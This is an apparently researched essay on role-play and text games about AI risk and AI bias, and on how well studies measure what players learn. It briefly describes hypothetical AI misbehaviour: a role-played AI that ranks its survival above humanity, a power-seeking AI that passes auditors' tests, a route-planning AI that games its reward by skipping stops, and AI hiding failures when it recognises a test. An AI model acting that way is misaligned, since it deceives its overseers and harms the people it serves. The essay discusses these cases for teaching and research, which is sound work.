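Suppose the Alphabet team begins with four units of "talent", which stand for its AI researchers. The players have ten minutes in their headquarters, perhaps a corner of the room, to agree on a plan. They assign three units to a general language model and one to another basic technology. They also choose two policy actions, at least one of which must be public. They publicly propose a safety pact with Tencent and privately try to hire away its researchers.

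The other teams are deciding at the same time, and none knows what the others have committed to. China publicly supports the pact while secretly using its cyber power to break into Alphabet's computers.

The facilitator then resolves everything together. In the version that Avin and colleagues describe, each unit of talent earns one die, and under the rules in the slides, a five or six is a success. If one success is enough, Alphabet has about a 70% chance of getting its language model with three dice (1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70). Adding the fourth unit of talent would have raised that to 80%. The model adds one unit of talent and unlocks further projects, including a text-completion product that increases the budget and an automated propaganda tool that increases soft power.

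The facilitator has to decide what the dice leave open, such as whether Tencent finds out who took its researchers and whether it would still sign the pact. If the break-in succeeds, the facilitator also decides whether China gets the language model that Alphabet finished on the same turn. The facilitator then tells the teams what the world looks like two years later. The whole round takes about half an hour.

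With only two policy actions, a government worried about unemployment, Taiwan and AI safety must leave one of them until later. In a scripted game, the author chooses which problems reach the player, but in the role-play, players can neglect a problem of their own accord and later see how it developed.

### The Singapore Agreement

In one online game, the American team wanted to stop the AI race, and over six years of game time it brokered an agreement to halt most research on more powerful AI. Washington would police Alphabet, Beijing would police Tencent, and everyone would share their safety research. The players called it the Singapore Agreement, after the voice channel where they negotiated.

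The agreement did not stop companies that nobody was playing from building more powerful AI. When the American player asked for a quick second draft, China's player left out a line that would have banned hacking and cost China a point of cyber power. The American player signed without noticing.

When China's cyber power came close to winning the game, the Americans agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into cyber weapons. Alphabet instead pursued human-level decision-making, the last big step before AGI. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, the United States responded with nuclear weapons, and China eventually won. By the time the American player realised what Alphabet was doing, the team had used both of its actions and the player spent the remaining two minutes or so in frustration.

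An essay can explain that agreements need inspectors, but this player learned from experience how easily they would give up on an agreement they had largely created. A scripted game would probably have offered a link marked "break the agreement", and a well-meaning player would have refused to click it. Nobody in the role-play offered that choice, and the player gave up on the agreement just by agreeing not to look.

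The game also shows what can go wrong with live adjudication. Before the attack on Alphabet, the facilitator told China's player in a private call that other countries would condone military action, which made the attack less of a gamble than it would be for a real government. Alphabet's move to keep its work secret surprised the facilitator, who thought afterwards that dice should have decided whether it succeeded. Alphabet's player had wanted secrecy all along but hadn't understood the rules for secret actions, and that confusion is not evidence of how technology companies behave.

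The American player also noticed that the rules allowed no shared victory. Another team's win would have been better than everybody losing, but the player felt that acting on this preference would spoil a fun, competitive game. In the race model, this reluctance would count as enmity between the teams, though here it came partly from politeness.

### What the facilitators remember

Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked for what recurred across 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, run between September 2020 and July 2024. A specialist in elicitation (drawing out people's judgements systematically) asked the three senior facilitators what policymakers most need to know about the next ten years of AI, which storylines and strategies kept appearing, and how running the game had changed their views.

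They found that races between teams were destabilising, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with their governments'. Players reached international agreements but struggled to keep them robust. Cybersecurity was critical, since a lead in AI is worth much less if a rival can steal it. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game. All of these features appeared in the Singapore game.

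Avin and colleagues had noticed some similar patterns earlier, in a small number of games with the new rules. Players often had to cooperate on safety for anyone to get a good outcome. Cooperation came more easily when it started early, or when a serious accident gave the players a common threat. But in almost all games, players kept putting as many resources as they could into more advanced technology, even when earlier advances had proved dangerous.

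These findings are recollections and observations by the people who ran the games, so they can't show how much any player learned. People also remember dramatic events, such as a simulated nuclear strike, better than quiet negotiation. Questioning three facilitators systematically makes one person's favourite story less likely to dominate, but it can't correct for a belief that all three share.

The evidence is also somewhat circular, because several of the game's designers helped write the paper and the facilitators ruled on the actions they were later asked to remember. A facilitator who expects agreements to fail may rule in ways that make them fail, then accurately report that agreements in the game tend to fail. The finding about cooperation has a similar problem, since everybody loses when global stability reaches zero, and this rule makes some cooperation necessary from the start.

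### Somebody has to play the AI

In Intelligence Rising, AI is mostly something the teams develop. A role-play can also have a participant play the AI, as in the tabletop exercise that helped the nonprofit AI Futures Project write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of superhuman AI arriving within a few years. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the team has run the exercise more than 30 times. It takes four hours and 8 to 14 people.

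The exercise starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The designers chose this moment because it is the last one for which their forecast feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Most runs end with superintelligence, which is sometimes misaligned and sometimes does what people intend. In some runs, the governments are so inattentive that power passes to the leading company. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated into a third world war.

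In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a game where one player was the American president and another represented the entire AI safety community. He first rolled dice to determine his character's values. The character wasn't evil, but it had to put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity whenever the two conflicted.

As in the two-player game with a secret goal card, one player knows the AI's goal and can hide it, but here a whole group can question him. In another run of the exercise, the players acting as companies tested an AI that wanted power but had some ethical limits. They mostly tested for outrageous behaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway, so they found nothing. The players made the auditors' mistake themselves, without an author arranging it.

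A human can't play a superintelligence very well, though. Adler says his plans were probably all worse than those a real one could devise. A facilitator can compensate by letting the AI's plans succeed more often, but has to guess how much more, with no real case to check the guess against.

### Thirty people and an activist

The biggest of these exercises are meant to show how little of the whole situation anyone can see. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA) held a three-hour "megagame", a role-play for a large group, on 3 December 2024. According to HvA's *Age of Intelligence*, 30 students, teachers and other staff played nine rounds in five teams, which represented world powers and technology giants. The richer countries had bigger research budgets and more skilled people.

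In the Amsterdam role-play, game master Karel Millenaar kept interrupting with new events. When a cyberattack grounded the world's aircraft, teams could no longer send representatives across the room, so they had to work out how to negotiate with people they couldn't reach. A text game could have described the same attack, but its players would have gone on clicking as before.

Two participants belonged to no team. One played an environmental activist, and the other played an investigative journalist looking for questionable deals. Avin and colleagues had admitted that their own game looked at AI from the viewpoint of powerful people and left out marginalised ones. Adding two outsiders helps a little, because a team that wants to hide something must consider who might find out.

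Players described the game as chaotic, and HvA considers the chaos part of what makes it meaningful. One player suggested that it is easy to let your morals slide when you have material goals to achieve. HvA planned to interview players and analyse the results later, so its account contains impressions of the afternoon but no evidence that anyone's understanding changed.

### The facilitator's beliefs

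Players can replay a scripted game and work out its rules, but in a role-play some of the most important rules are in the facilitator's head, and they may change between rounds without anyone noticing.

Suppose a team secretly breaks an agreement in each of five rounds. A facilitator who thinks spies are effective may give the other teams a one-in-three chance of catching it each time, which leaves the team about a 13% chance of getting through all five rounds undetected. A facilitator who thinks spies are half as effective will use one in six, which raises the team's chance to 40%. Two groups could therefore make identical decisions and leave with opposite opinions about whether countries can trust each other to slow down AI.

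Avin and colleagues try to address this in the debrief, the guided discussion after play. The facilitator reveals whatever was hidden, and players record any disagreements with how the facilitator resolved their actions. This is an advantage over a text game, whose author usually isn't there to argue with. A player who works in computer security can explain to the group why the break-in was far too easy. But this depends on having such a player, and a group of students may accept what the facilitator says.

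Players' knowledge also affects how they play. Avin and colleagues found that most people had some idea of what an American president can do, but many knew much less about what the head of an AI lab can do. The number of research options also overwhelmed some players, who chose at random or took the first one that seemed good enough. The designers suspect that real decision-makers might be similarly overwhelmed if AI progress speeds up. That is possible, but a real lab would have staff to study the options.

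### A few hundred seats

With the 4 to 12 players that CSER says are typical, 43 games over nearly four years would have had room for 172 to 516 people. By comparison, *Universal Paperclips* reached 450,000 people in its first 11 days. Each role-play session also needs someone who can run it and enough players who are free at the same time.

A group role-play reaches few people, but that matters less if they have influence over AI. Congressional staff and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part in AI Futures Project's exercises. RAND's exercises simulate a meeting of the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security. Running one is a very good use of a facilitator's afternoon if some of the participants may one day attend the real meeting. It is much less obviously worthwhile for a school, which could instead give every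 pupil a free text game and spend the afternoon discussing it.

Shorter exercises may teach more than their designers expect. One player who tried a 90-minute AI wargame and AI Futures Project's much longer one thought they had learned about as much from each. The player wished the results of both games depended less on a game master's hurried rulings.

### Is the outcome evidence about the world?

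Designers of these exercises hope to learn from them as well as teach, so it matters whether a war over Taiwan in three games out of ten is evidence about the real risk of such a war.

Avin and colleagues have some evidence that role-play can predict what people will do. They cite Kesten Green and colleagues, who found that both experts and novices were very bad at forecasting decisions in conflicts, even when they tried to imagine the other person's position. Groups who acted out the roles and interacted with one another came much closer to what the real parties had decided. People seem to be bad at imagining several moves and countermoves alone.

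But those researchers could compare the role-plays with real decisions. Nobody can yet do that for the arrival of superintelligence, and one of the main parties would be a kind of mind no player has met.

A stronger argument is that role-play can turn up options and consequences that people had overlooked. In one run of the *AI 2027* exercise, missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, even more important. If the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds 3 a month, a month's production equals 3% of the total, but this rises to 10% if missiles destroy 70 units. A player then realised that new chips could also become more important without a war, if somebody invented a much more efficient kind of AI that needed them.

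Nobody has to trust the facilitator to accept an idea that came from the game, because anyone can check it afterwards with ordinary reasoning. One game is enough to produce such an idea, even if the events in it are unlikely.

How often an outcome occurs in these games is not a reliable guide to its real probability. Most runs of the *AI 2027* exercise end in superintelligence, but they begin with an AI that already programs better than any human, and its abilities then grow at the pace the designers forecast. Cyberattacks occur in every run, but every run begins just after a theft. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that their own game assumes fairly rapid progress, partly to make it more dramatic, and facilitators say so in every debrief. Facilitators and players also often come from the same small field and have read the same arguments. Thirty games among such people are much less informative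 than thirty independent forecasts, because one mistaken assumption could affect all thirty games.

The advice to players can make outcomes even stranger. In the early free-form games, facilitators suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought had a 10% chance of being taken. A game with 40 actions would contain about four of these. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening in reality would be one in 10,000. This is useful for exploration, but it makes the resulting story a poor forecast.

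Designers could get somewhat better evidence by changing one assumption and playing again. One player described two games of the *AI 2027* exercise that come close to this. In the first, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, it led an agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried one, and the AIs won easily because China had fewer chips and little to offer an American government that didn't share its fears.

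One game of each version is not enough to show that a pause depends on Washington. One of the organisers thought China could have played more boldly, and the outcome could reflect either a cautious player or the country's weak position. Telling these apart would require several groups to play each version, preferably under facilitators who disagree about how hard a pause would be to negotiate.

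## What has been measured in people who played games about AI?

Facilitators can describe what happened in a role-play, but finding out what players learned requires testing them. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a game about alignment or catastrophic risk. Three quick searches, two of the preprint server arXiv and one of the open web, found none, but they left out PubMed and could easily have missed a study.

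The most likely candidate is an evaluation of Intelligence Rising. CSER says the team surveys participants before and after the exercise and will publish the results "shortly", and Gruetzemacher and colleagues list an evaluation by Mani and others as forthcoming. The searches didn't find it, but none of them included Mani's name. If it appears, it may measure opinion, since one of the exercise's stated purposes is to make transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible". Another purpose is to teach lessons from research on AI governance, and the team could only measure whether players learned those lessons by asking questions that have better and worse answers.

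Researchers have tested people who played games about related subjects, mostly bias in AI. The studies are small, and their questions differ a lot.

### Players who say they understand

In *Echoes of Algorithm*, the player is a journalist investigating why a company keeps rejecting a well-qualified woman. The player questions people in human resources and IT, then has to show the chief executive the right evidence before he will admit that the company's AI has a problem. In *Exploring algorithmic bias through games*, Li (2025) gave 42 university students a questionnaire before and after they played.

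Most of the "knowledge" questions asked students to rate their own understanding. Students marked their agreement, from 1 to 5, with six statements such as "I understand what 'algorithmic bias' means", and the average rose from 3.72 to 4.01. A student who finished the game confident but mistaken would also have given a higher rating. One of the six statements, about what responsible AI should focus on, is an opinion.

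Only one question had a correct answer, and Li asked it only after play, so there is no earlier score for comparison. It asked for an example of bias in hiring, and 36 students (83.7%) correctly chose a preference for candidates who live near the office. (The figures don't quite fit, since 36 is 83.7% of 43, not 42.) Students could also have learned the answer from the questionnaire before play, which mentioned that AI may discriminate through factors "like commute distance".

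The game's subject is related to alignment. A company that wants good staff trains an AI on its past hiring decisions, which are a poor proxy for good judgement, and the AI learns to repeat old prejudices. But the AI has no hidden aims and doesn't resist correction, so the game covers only the beginning of the argument for catastrophic risk.

Other researchers have relied on self-ratings too. In *FairPlay* (2025), players with different priorities negotiate over how to make a dataset fairer. When asked afterwards whether the game had improved their understanding of bias, they gave an average rating of 3.3 out of 5, barely above neutral.

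*Gamifying XAI* (2024) describes a better design, in which some people used a gamified explainer of neural networks and others used a plain one. The gamified group tended to feel they had learned more, but the difference could be due to chance. So could the difference in average quiz scores, which were 92.5% and 97.5% for the two groups. With scores that high, the quiz was probably too easy to show whether one version taught more than the other.

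### Players who answer questions

The best evidence of learning comes from ImaginAItion, a party game about image generators. Three players see a picture, and each tries to get an AI to reproduce it using as few words as possible. They vote for the closest copy, and whoever wrote the longest prompt loses a point. To do well, a player has to guess which details the AI will add on its own. One man carefully described a smiling white man with a brown beard and a blue T-shirt, then discovered that the picture had been generated from the prompt "A man".

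Ma, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy through Reflections on Prompts*, tested the game on 30 adults in ten groups of three. Before and after six rounds, the players answered seven open questions in writing, including one on how image generators represent social and cultural elements. The researchers marked 38.4% of the answers accurate before play and 73.0% afterwards. They call this a 35% improvement in their abstract, but the share of accurate answers rose by 35 percentage points, which nearly doubled it. About 6% of answers got worse, mostly because players who started with no view ended up with a wrong one.

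These players had to explain an idea in their own words, which is much harder to fake than a self-rating. The idea matters for alignment because the AI fills the gaps in a short instruction with whatever was common in its training data. But a player can know that "CEO" tends to produce a middle-aged white man without understanding how people could lose control of an AI.

The board game AI Odyssey ends in a fight against a rogue AI, but it doesn't show players how an AI comes to have a bad goal. Players work at a company called RoboCool, where they collect data cards and train their own AIs. When somebody's AI reaches level three, the player with the second-highest number of data sets becomes the rogue, and the others try to destroy that player's data. "I did not choose to be the bad AI!" an 11-year-old complained after losing. Her complaint was fair, because nothing about how she trained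 her AI had given it a bad goal.

In *AI Odyssey*, Ding and Holland (2025) tried the game with nine people from three families, whom they found through friends and relatives. Everyone took the same ten-question multiple-choice test before and after playing. Two people gained two points, two lost one point and five stayed the same. The paper reports an average gain of 0.19 points, but the gains in its table average 0.22. On the question about ethical issues, all four people who had been right before playing were wrong afterwards, and two others went from wrong to right. With so few people, guessing could easily account for some of these changes.

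Both players who improved came from the one family that played twice. That family stopped to check the rules 51 times in its first game and 3 times in its second. A girl from another family said she would have to understand how to play before she could focus on the learning, which is a good reason for designers to keep the rules short. In Ding and Holland's survey of the five children, interest in AI rose by an average of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

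### Players who change their minds

Solyst, Nakigozi and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Transformational Games to Support Socio-ethical Reasoning about Generative AI*, tried two classroom games with 16 girls aged 13 to 18 at a summer workshop, which also included lessons on AI and bias. The researchers mostly asked for opinions. In *Diversity Duel*, pairs of players compete to get the most diverse picture of, say, construction workers from an image generator, using no more than six words. In *Secret Agent*, four players build a prompt together, two words at a time, while one of them secretly tries to make the picture less diverse.

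Before *Diversity Duel*, ten girls said that a set of AI-generated pictures of doctors and nurses was good, and one said it wasn't. Afterwards, they were asked about a different set, showing executives and their assistants, and five said it was good while seven said it wasn't. Some girls may just have liked the new pictures less. The number who disagreed that "Bias in AI is not harmful" rose from 7 before *Secret Agent* to 13 after it. The researchers also wanted the girls to learn that some bias is harmless or even necessary, so a girl who had learned this could sensibly have answered "neutral".

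The girls' written reasons are more useful. One girl first approved of the pictures because they looked real, but after playing she pointed out that each prompt had produced only one gender. From answers like these, Solyst and colleagues judged that eight girls understood more after *Diversity Duel*, two understood less and six hadn't changed.

*Secret Agent* also partly resembles auditing a deceptive AI, since players try to identify a saboteur from the words that person added. Nobody tested whether the girls saw this connection. They sometimes relied on suspicious body language, which an AI doesn't have.

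Li's students also became warier of AI. The number who disagreed that they trusted algorithms more than humans rose from 15 of 42 before playing to 28 afterwards. That may be wise, but some algorithms are fairer than the people they replace, and the question doesn't measure whether a student would recognise a fairer algorithm.

### What talks and videos do

Researchers have measured changes in opinion about catastrophic risk after talks, videos and articles rather than games. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.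 About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both surveys for 89 of them.

The mean estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The survey offered seven ranges, and the mean was calculated from the middle of each. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because it moved up by just one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

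Alexia Georgiadis ran a larger study for the Existential Risk Observatory, which wants the public to know more about these risks. In ten surveys of 50 people each, American and Dutch adults read a news article or watched a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles, but the study didn't measure how long either effect lasted.

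The study counted people's awareness as raised if they gave a higher estimate or moved AI up their list of possible causes of extinction. Someone who watched attentively and decided the danger was smaller than they had thought would therefore count as unaffected.

Both studies found an average rise of six to seven percentage points. A game with the same effect would be about as persuasive as a news item, though the player would probably spend longer on it.

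### Why a higher estimate isn't better understanding

Suppose that Ruth and Omar both put the risk of catastrophe at 20% before playing a game. Ruth finishes it believing that AIs will grow to hate people, and raises her estimate to 50%. Omar learns that the argument requires three things to go wrong: developers give an AI the wrong goal without noticing, the AI hides that goal, and nobody can stop the AI once it acts. He gives each step a 50% chance if the earlier ones have happened, multiplies them and gets 12.5%. In a survey that asked only for estimates, the game would appear to have worked on Ruth and failed on Omar, even though only Omar understood the argument.

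Nobody can check their estimates against a correct answer, because informed people disagree about what the risk is. Asking how confident people are doesn't help much either. Average confidence rose at Harvard, and Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people who changed their estimates had gained clarity, but Ruth is probably more confident too.

A better question would use an unfamiliar case, like the hospital that rewards short waiting times. Here is another:

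*A bus company trains an AI to plan routes and rewards it when buses reach the last stop on time. Punctuality improves, but more passengers complain. What might the AI be doing, and would a cleverer AI solve the problem?*

A good answer would be that arriving on time at the last stop is a proxy for getting passengers where they want to go, and that the AI may be skipping stops. It would also include the point that a cleverer AI might only find ways to skip more stops without drawing complaints. Ruth could instead answer that the AI dislikes passengers, which would show the researcher what she had misunderstood.

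Researchers could also usefully ask players for the best objection to the argument they have just met, and for a defender's reply. A player might write that companies will see small failures in weak AIs and fix them before building strong ones. A defender could reply that an AI that can recognise a test might hide the failure. Players can get full marks whether or not the argument convinced them, so the task measures understanding separately from agreement. It would also show if a game had taught only one side.

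### What a before-and-after study can't rule out

All but two of these are pre-post studies, which question the same people before and after an activity. They had no control group, so it is hard to know what caused a change. The exceptions are *Gamifying XAI*, which compared two versions, and *FairPlay*, whose players rated the game only after playing.

People may give the answer they think the researcher wants. After an hour of competing to make pictures more diverse, a teenager can tell what the organisers think about bias. The audience at Harvard answered anonymously, but they had just heard a speaker argue for high estimates, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that this may have pressured them.

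Practice can raise scores too. The families who played AI Odyssey answered the same ten questions before and after, with only a game or two in between. Questions asked before a game can also direct players' attention. Someone who has just struggled to say how image generators represent culture will look out for it while playing ImaginAItion, and may learn more than someone who plays at a party without being asked first. Ma and colleagues say that without a control group they can't separate the effect of the game from the effect of seeing the examples.

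Self-selection makes it risky to apply the results to anyone else. Before the talk, which was based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the audience's median estimate was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Dropout may also have biased the results. At Harvard, 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they found the talk unconvincing, the rise among those who stayed is misleading.

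A control group solves the problems of guessing and practice fairly well, as long as both groups answer the same questions and are equally likely to guess what the researcher wants. It doesn't solve self-selection, because a trial with volunteers measures the effect only on people who volunteer.

### How many people a fair trial needs

A researcher could compare a choice-based game with an essay that makes the same argument by randomly assigning people to one or the other. Detecting a smaller difference between the two would require more people.

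Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, which usually means that about two-thirds of people score within 10 points of the average. A difference of 0.3 standard deviations is then 3 points. With 175 people in each group, the gap between the two averages varies by luck with a standard deviation of 10 × √(2/175) ≈ 1.07 points. By the usual convention, researchers take a gap seriously if luck would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Here, that means a gap of more than about 2.1 points (1.96 × 1.07). If the game's real advantage is 3 points, the trial has about an 80% chance of finding a gap of more than 2.1 points, which statisticians call 80% power.

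The general formula for the number of people in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. It gives 175 people for a difference of 0.3, about 63 for 0.5 and about 392 for 0.2.

If Li had split the 42 students into two groups of 21, the study would have had only about a 16% chance of detecting a true 3-point advantage for the game. Only a gap of more than 6 points would have been statistically significant, so a positive result would have been at least double the true advantage.

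### A game against an essay

The game could be the one about safety testing. A player reads about 2,100 words, so the essay should be the same length, and it should use the same facts and examples. Both groups should get 20 minutes, and essay readers who finish early can reread. The essay should be written by someone who believes essays can teach well, because a game can easily beat a dull essay.

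The invitation should describe a study of online reading and games without mentioning AI, so that it doesn't attract only people who already worry about AI. Participants don't need a test beforehand, because random assignment makes the groups similar on average, and a test would give away what to look for.

The main test should come four weeks later, when the excitement of playing has worn off. It could include the bus company case, another unfamiliar case and the request for the best objection and a reply. If one person in five doesn't return for the test, the researcher needs to start with 219 people in each group to finish with 175. The researcher should also report how many people dropped out of each group, since a boring essay might lose everyone except its most interested readers.

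Two people should mark every answer without knowing which group it came from. Ideally, one would think the risk of catastrophe is high and the other would think it is low, and they would agree on the marking scheme before seeing any answers. Players should estimate the risk last, so the researcher can see whether their opinions and understanding changed together.

If the game and the essay produced equal results, the researcher still wouldn't know whether both had taught something or neither had. Comparing them with a third group of 219 people who read about an unrelated subject would show which.

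Testing a group role-play this way would be much harder, because players in the same session hear the same arguments and rulings. If a tenth of the variation in scores came from which session people attended, a study with 12-player sessions would need about 368 players to estimate the average score as precisely as a study of 175 people playing alone. That is 31 sessions, which would take nearly three years at the pace of Intelligence Rising.

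The text game is far cheaper to test. Ma and colleagues gave each player a $15 gift card for an hour. At that rate, paying all 657 people in a three-group trial would cost $9,855, slightly less than one of the Future of Life Institute's $10,000 grand prizes. That total doesn't include the work of marking the answers.

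## What do studies of games on other serious subjects show?

Educational games on other subjects outperform ordinary teaching by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. A trial with 175 people in each group could detect an advantage of that size for a game over an essay.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Serious Games* (Wouters, van Nimwegen and colleagues, 2013) combined 39 studies with 5,547 participants. People who learned from a game scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than those who had lectures, reading or exercises on the same material. In a class of a hundred, that would move an average pupil from about 50th place to 39th. *Digital Games, Design, and Learning* (Clark, Tanner-Smith and Killingsworth, 2016) found a similar average difference, 0.33 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.48.

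The advantage seems to last for a while. When researchers retested people, usually one to five weeks later, those who had played were still 0.36 standard deviations ahead. But Wouters and colleagues didn't find games reliably more motivating than other teaching, even though motivation is the usual reason for using a game.

### How far to trust the average

The advantage nearly disappears in the stricter studies, which randomly assigned each person to a game or to other teaching. Wouters and colleagues found an average difference of 0.08 in these studies, which could easily be due to chance, compared with 0.44 in the rest. If a school has one class play a game while another has normal lessons, an enthusiastic teacher may account for some of the difference.

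A game's measured advantage also depends on what it is compared with. Games had an average advantage of only 0.06 over lectures, slides and reading, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that a game will teach better than an essay. However, almost all of those studies gave people only one session with the game. Across all the studies, the advantage was 0.10 with a single session and 0.54 with several, so the small advantage over reading may be partly because players had so little time to get used to the game.

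More recent evidence is more favourable to games. In 2026, *Effectiveness of Digital Serious Games on Knowledge and Attitudes in Public Health* combined 40 randomised trials with a total of 8,764 participants. Games improved both knowledge and attitudes more than traditional or non-interactive teaching did, and the gains were larger when people played several times. The results varied a lot between trials, but they suggest that games can keep their advantage when participants are randomly assigned.

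Other reviews are harder to use. In *Serious Gaming and Gamification Education in Health Professions*, five studies found no difference between games and other digital teaching, and one found a large advantage for a game over an online posting. The reviewers rated this evidence low quality. *Game-based learning in early childhood education* reports an average gain of 0.46 in cognitive development from 136 studies with 1,426 participants. That total conflicts with its statement that the smallest study had 20 participants, because 136 studies would then have at least 2,720.

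An average also hides the differences between good and bad games. Members of Clark's team make this point in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Can Typical Educational Games Support Learning Within Curriculum?*, where they compare asking whether games are good for learning to asking whether books are. When researchers compared an improved version of a game with the standard version, the improved one was 0.34 standard deviations better. Improving a game therefore made about as much difference as using one at all. The intrinsic version of *Zombie Division* is one such improvement.

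The results on graphics are somewhat encouraging for people who write text games. Games that used text or simple diagrams had an average advantage of 0.46, while photorealistic games had an advantage of 0.14, which could be due to chance. The results on stories are less encouraging, because games without a story did better than games with one (0.46 versus 0.25), though this difference could also be due to chance.

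### A choice-based story about research ethics

Of the games researchers have tested, Academical is probably the most similar to an AI safety text game. It is a choice-based game with nine scenarios about conducting research responsibly. In each scenario, a question that seems to have an obvious answer becomes harder, for example because one person has power over another. The player can experience a story from more than one character's perspective.

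*Teaching Responsible Conduct of Research Through an Interactive Storytelling Game* (2020) describes a pilot study that compared the game Academical with web-based material from an existing course. Players were significantly more engaged, and they scored comparably or better on tests of the subject. This was only a pilot, and online course material may be easy to beat on engagement. Still, the comparison is fairer than one with no teaching, because students would otherwise have used that material.

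Five years later, *Clicking some of the silly options* (Hwang, Johnson-Bey and colleagues, 2025) compared the hand-written game with a dynamic version of one scenario, in which software chose which passages came next during play. The dynamic version offered four to six replies at a time instead of one or two, and players couldn't finish until they had covered every learning goal.

Of the 49 people recruited for the hand-written version, 28 completed the study, compared with 22 of the 69 recruited for the dynamic one. They played for about 20 minutes, then wrote down what they had enjoyed most and least. Half of the dynamic group complained of going round in loops, and one player felt they were "treading water instead of moving forward". A quarter of those who played the hand-written version found it too simple.

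Hwang and colleagues didn't test what anyone had learned, and people who hated a version may have left without saying so. The loops occurred because the designers wanted to be sure that nobody missed a lesson, so the game kept returning players to whatever they hadn't covered. In the hand-written version, a bad choice could end the scenario quickly. It may be better for a game about AI to let some players fail early and start again, though its author will also be tempted to show every player every idea.

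### Energy and climate

Games about energy and climate are closer in subject to AI risk, since they deal with large, delayed harms and disputed policies. Most studies of such games recruit small groups, often of people who already care about the subject. *When citizens and researchers learn from a serious game* instead put a full game, developed with energy modellers, into a large population survey in Switzerland.

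Playing the game had no significant general effect on people's support for policy or on their efficacy, roughly their sense that they can understand and influence politics. It did shift their support for expanding particular energy sources in the direction the game implied. People seem to have learned specific lessons without becoming more committed overall. Similarly, a game in which limits on computing power always prevent disaster might persuade players to support those limits, whether or not they would work outside the game, without changing players' general level of concern.

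Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Prompt Humans?*, found a different pattern with EcoEcho, a game about a scientist from a future that runs on clean energy. He travels back in time, for personal reasons, to prevent that future. The player types messages to persuade a journalist, a union leader and a minister to help him, and each return to the future shows more damage through the window.

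The average score for environmentally friendly behaviour rose from 3.40 to 4.09 among the 23 players. Their average score for attitudes to the environment rose only from 3.15 to 3.30, which could be due to chance. For behaviour, however, the first survey measured what players already did, and the second measured what they intended to do. People's intentions tend to be better than their habits, so some of the rise may have nothing to do with the game. The study had no control group to help settle this.

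Players of EcoEcho also voted on clean energy four times during the story. Most supported it at the start, then voted against it in the middle, often because their character would have done so. After seeing the ruined world at the end, most gave it their full support. Designers of AI games who plan to record players' choices as data should remember that somebody who releases an unsafe model may only be playing the part of a reckless executive.

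In ClimarisQ, the player accepts or rejects policies while trying to keep ecology, money and popularity above zero. Rising carbon dioxide makes heatwaves and floods more likely but doesn't determine when they happen. This would be a good rule for a game about AI, since the *Civilization* mod makes disaster certain once a counter fills.

Faranda, Taligrot and colleagues (2026) surveyed 77 people who had played *ClimarisQ*, a game the researchers had designed themselves. Players rated its scientific content at about 4.4 out of 5, but most said the game hadn't substantially changed their everyday lives. The respondents were mainly educated adults who had chosen to answer, and the survey measured what they thought they had learned rather than testing their knowledge. The researchers now recommend the game mainly for sessions where a facilitator helps people discuss what happened.

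Researchers have collected much more data on World Climate, the best-known climate game for groups. Players act as delegates to United Nations negotiations and offer emissions cuts, and a computer model then calculates how much the world would warm. Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 participants in eight countries before and after a session (*Combining Role-Play with Interactive Simulation to Motivate Informed Climate Action*, 2018). Participants' knowledge, sense of urgency, hope and intention to act all increased.

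Players whose sense of urgency grew also tended to become more willing to act, but gains in knowledge weren't associated with greater willingness. The study compared players before and after the game, so it can't show that urgency made them more willing. It does suggest that a campaigner and a teacher who ran the same session could look at different survey questions and reach different conclusions about which parts of the game to keep.

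### Learning to recognise a lie by telling one

In the misinformation game Bad News, the player spreads fake news and tries to gain followers without losing credibility. The design draws on inoculation theory, the idea that exposing people to a weakened form of manipulation helps them resist it later. Players learn how a deception works by carrying it out, as they would when playing a misaligned AI.

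Maertens and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, had people play Bad News or Tetris and then rate the reliability of headlines. Bad News players rated misleading headlines as less reliable than Tetris players did. In an experiment with 151 people who rated headlines at regular intervals, the effect lasted for at least three months. In another, with 194 people and no regular testing, it was no longer significant after two months. The repeated tests may have served as practice.

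But a lower rating for fake headlines doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed earlier trials and found that players had mostly become more suspicious of all headlines, including true ones. A game about deceptive AI could have the same effect. A player who learned to distrust every system would catch the deceptive agent in *AI Guardians*, but would also shut down every honest one. Tests of such a game should therefore include some trustworthy systems.

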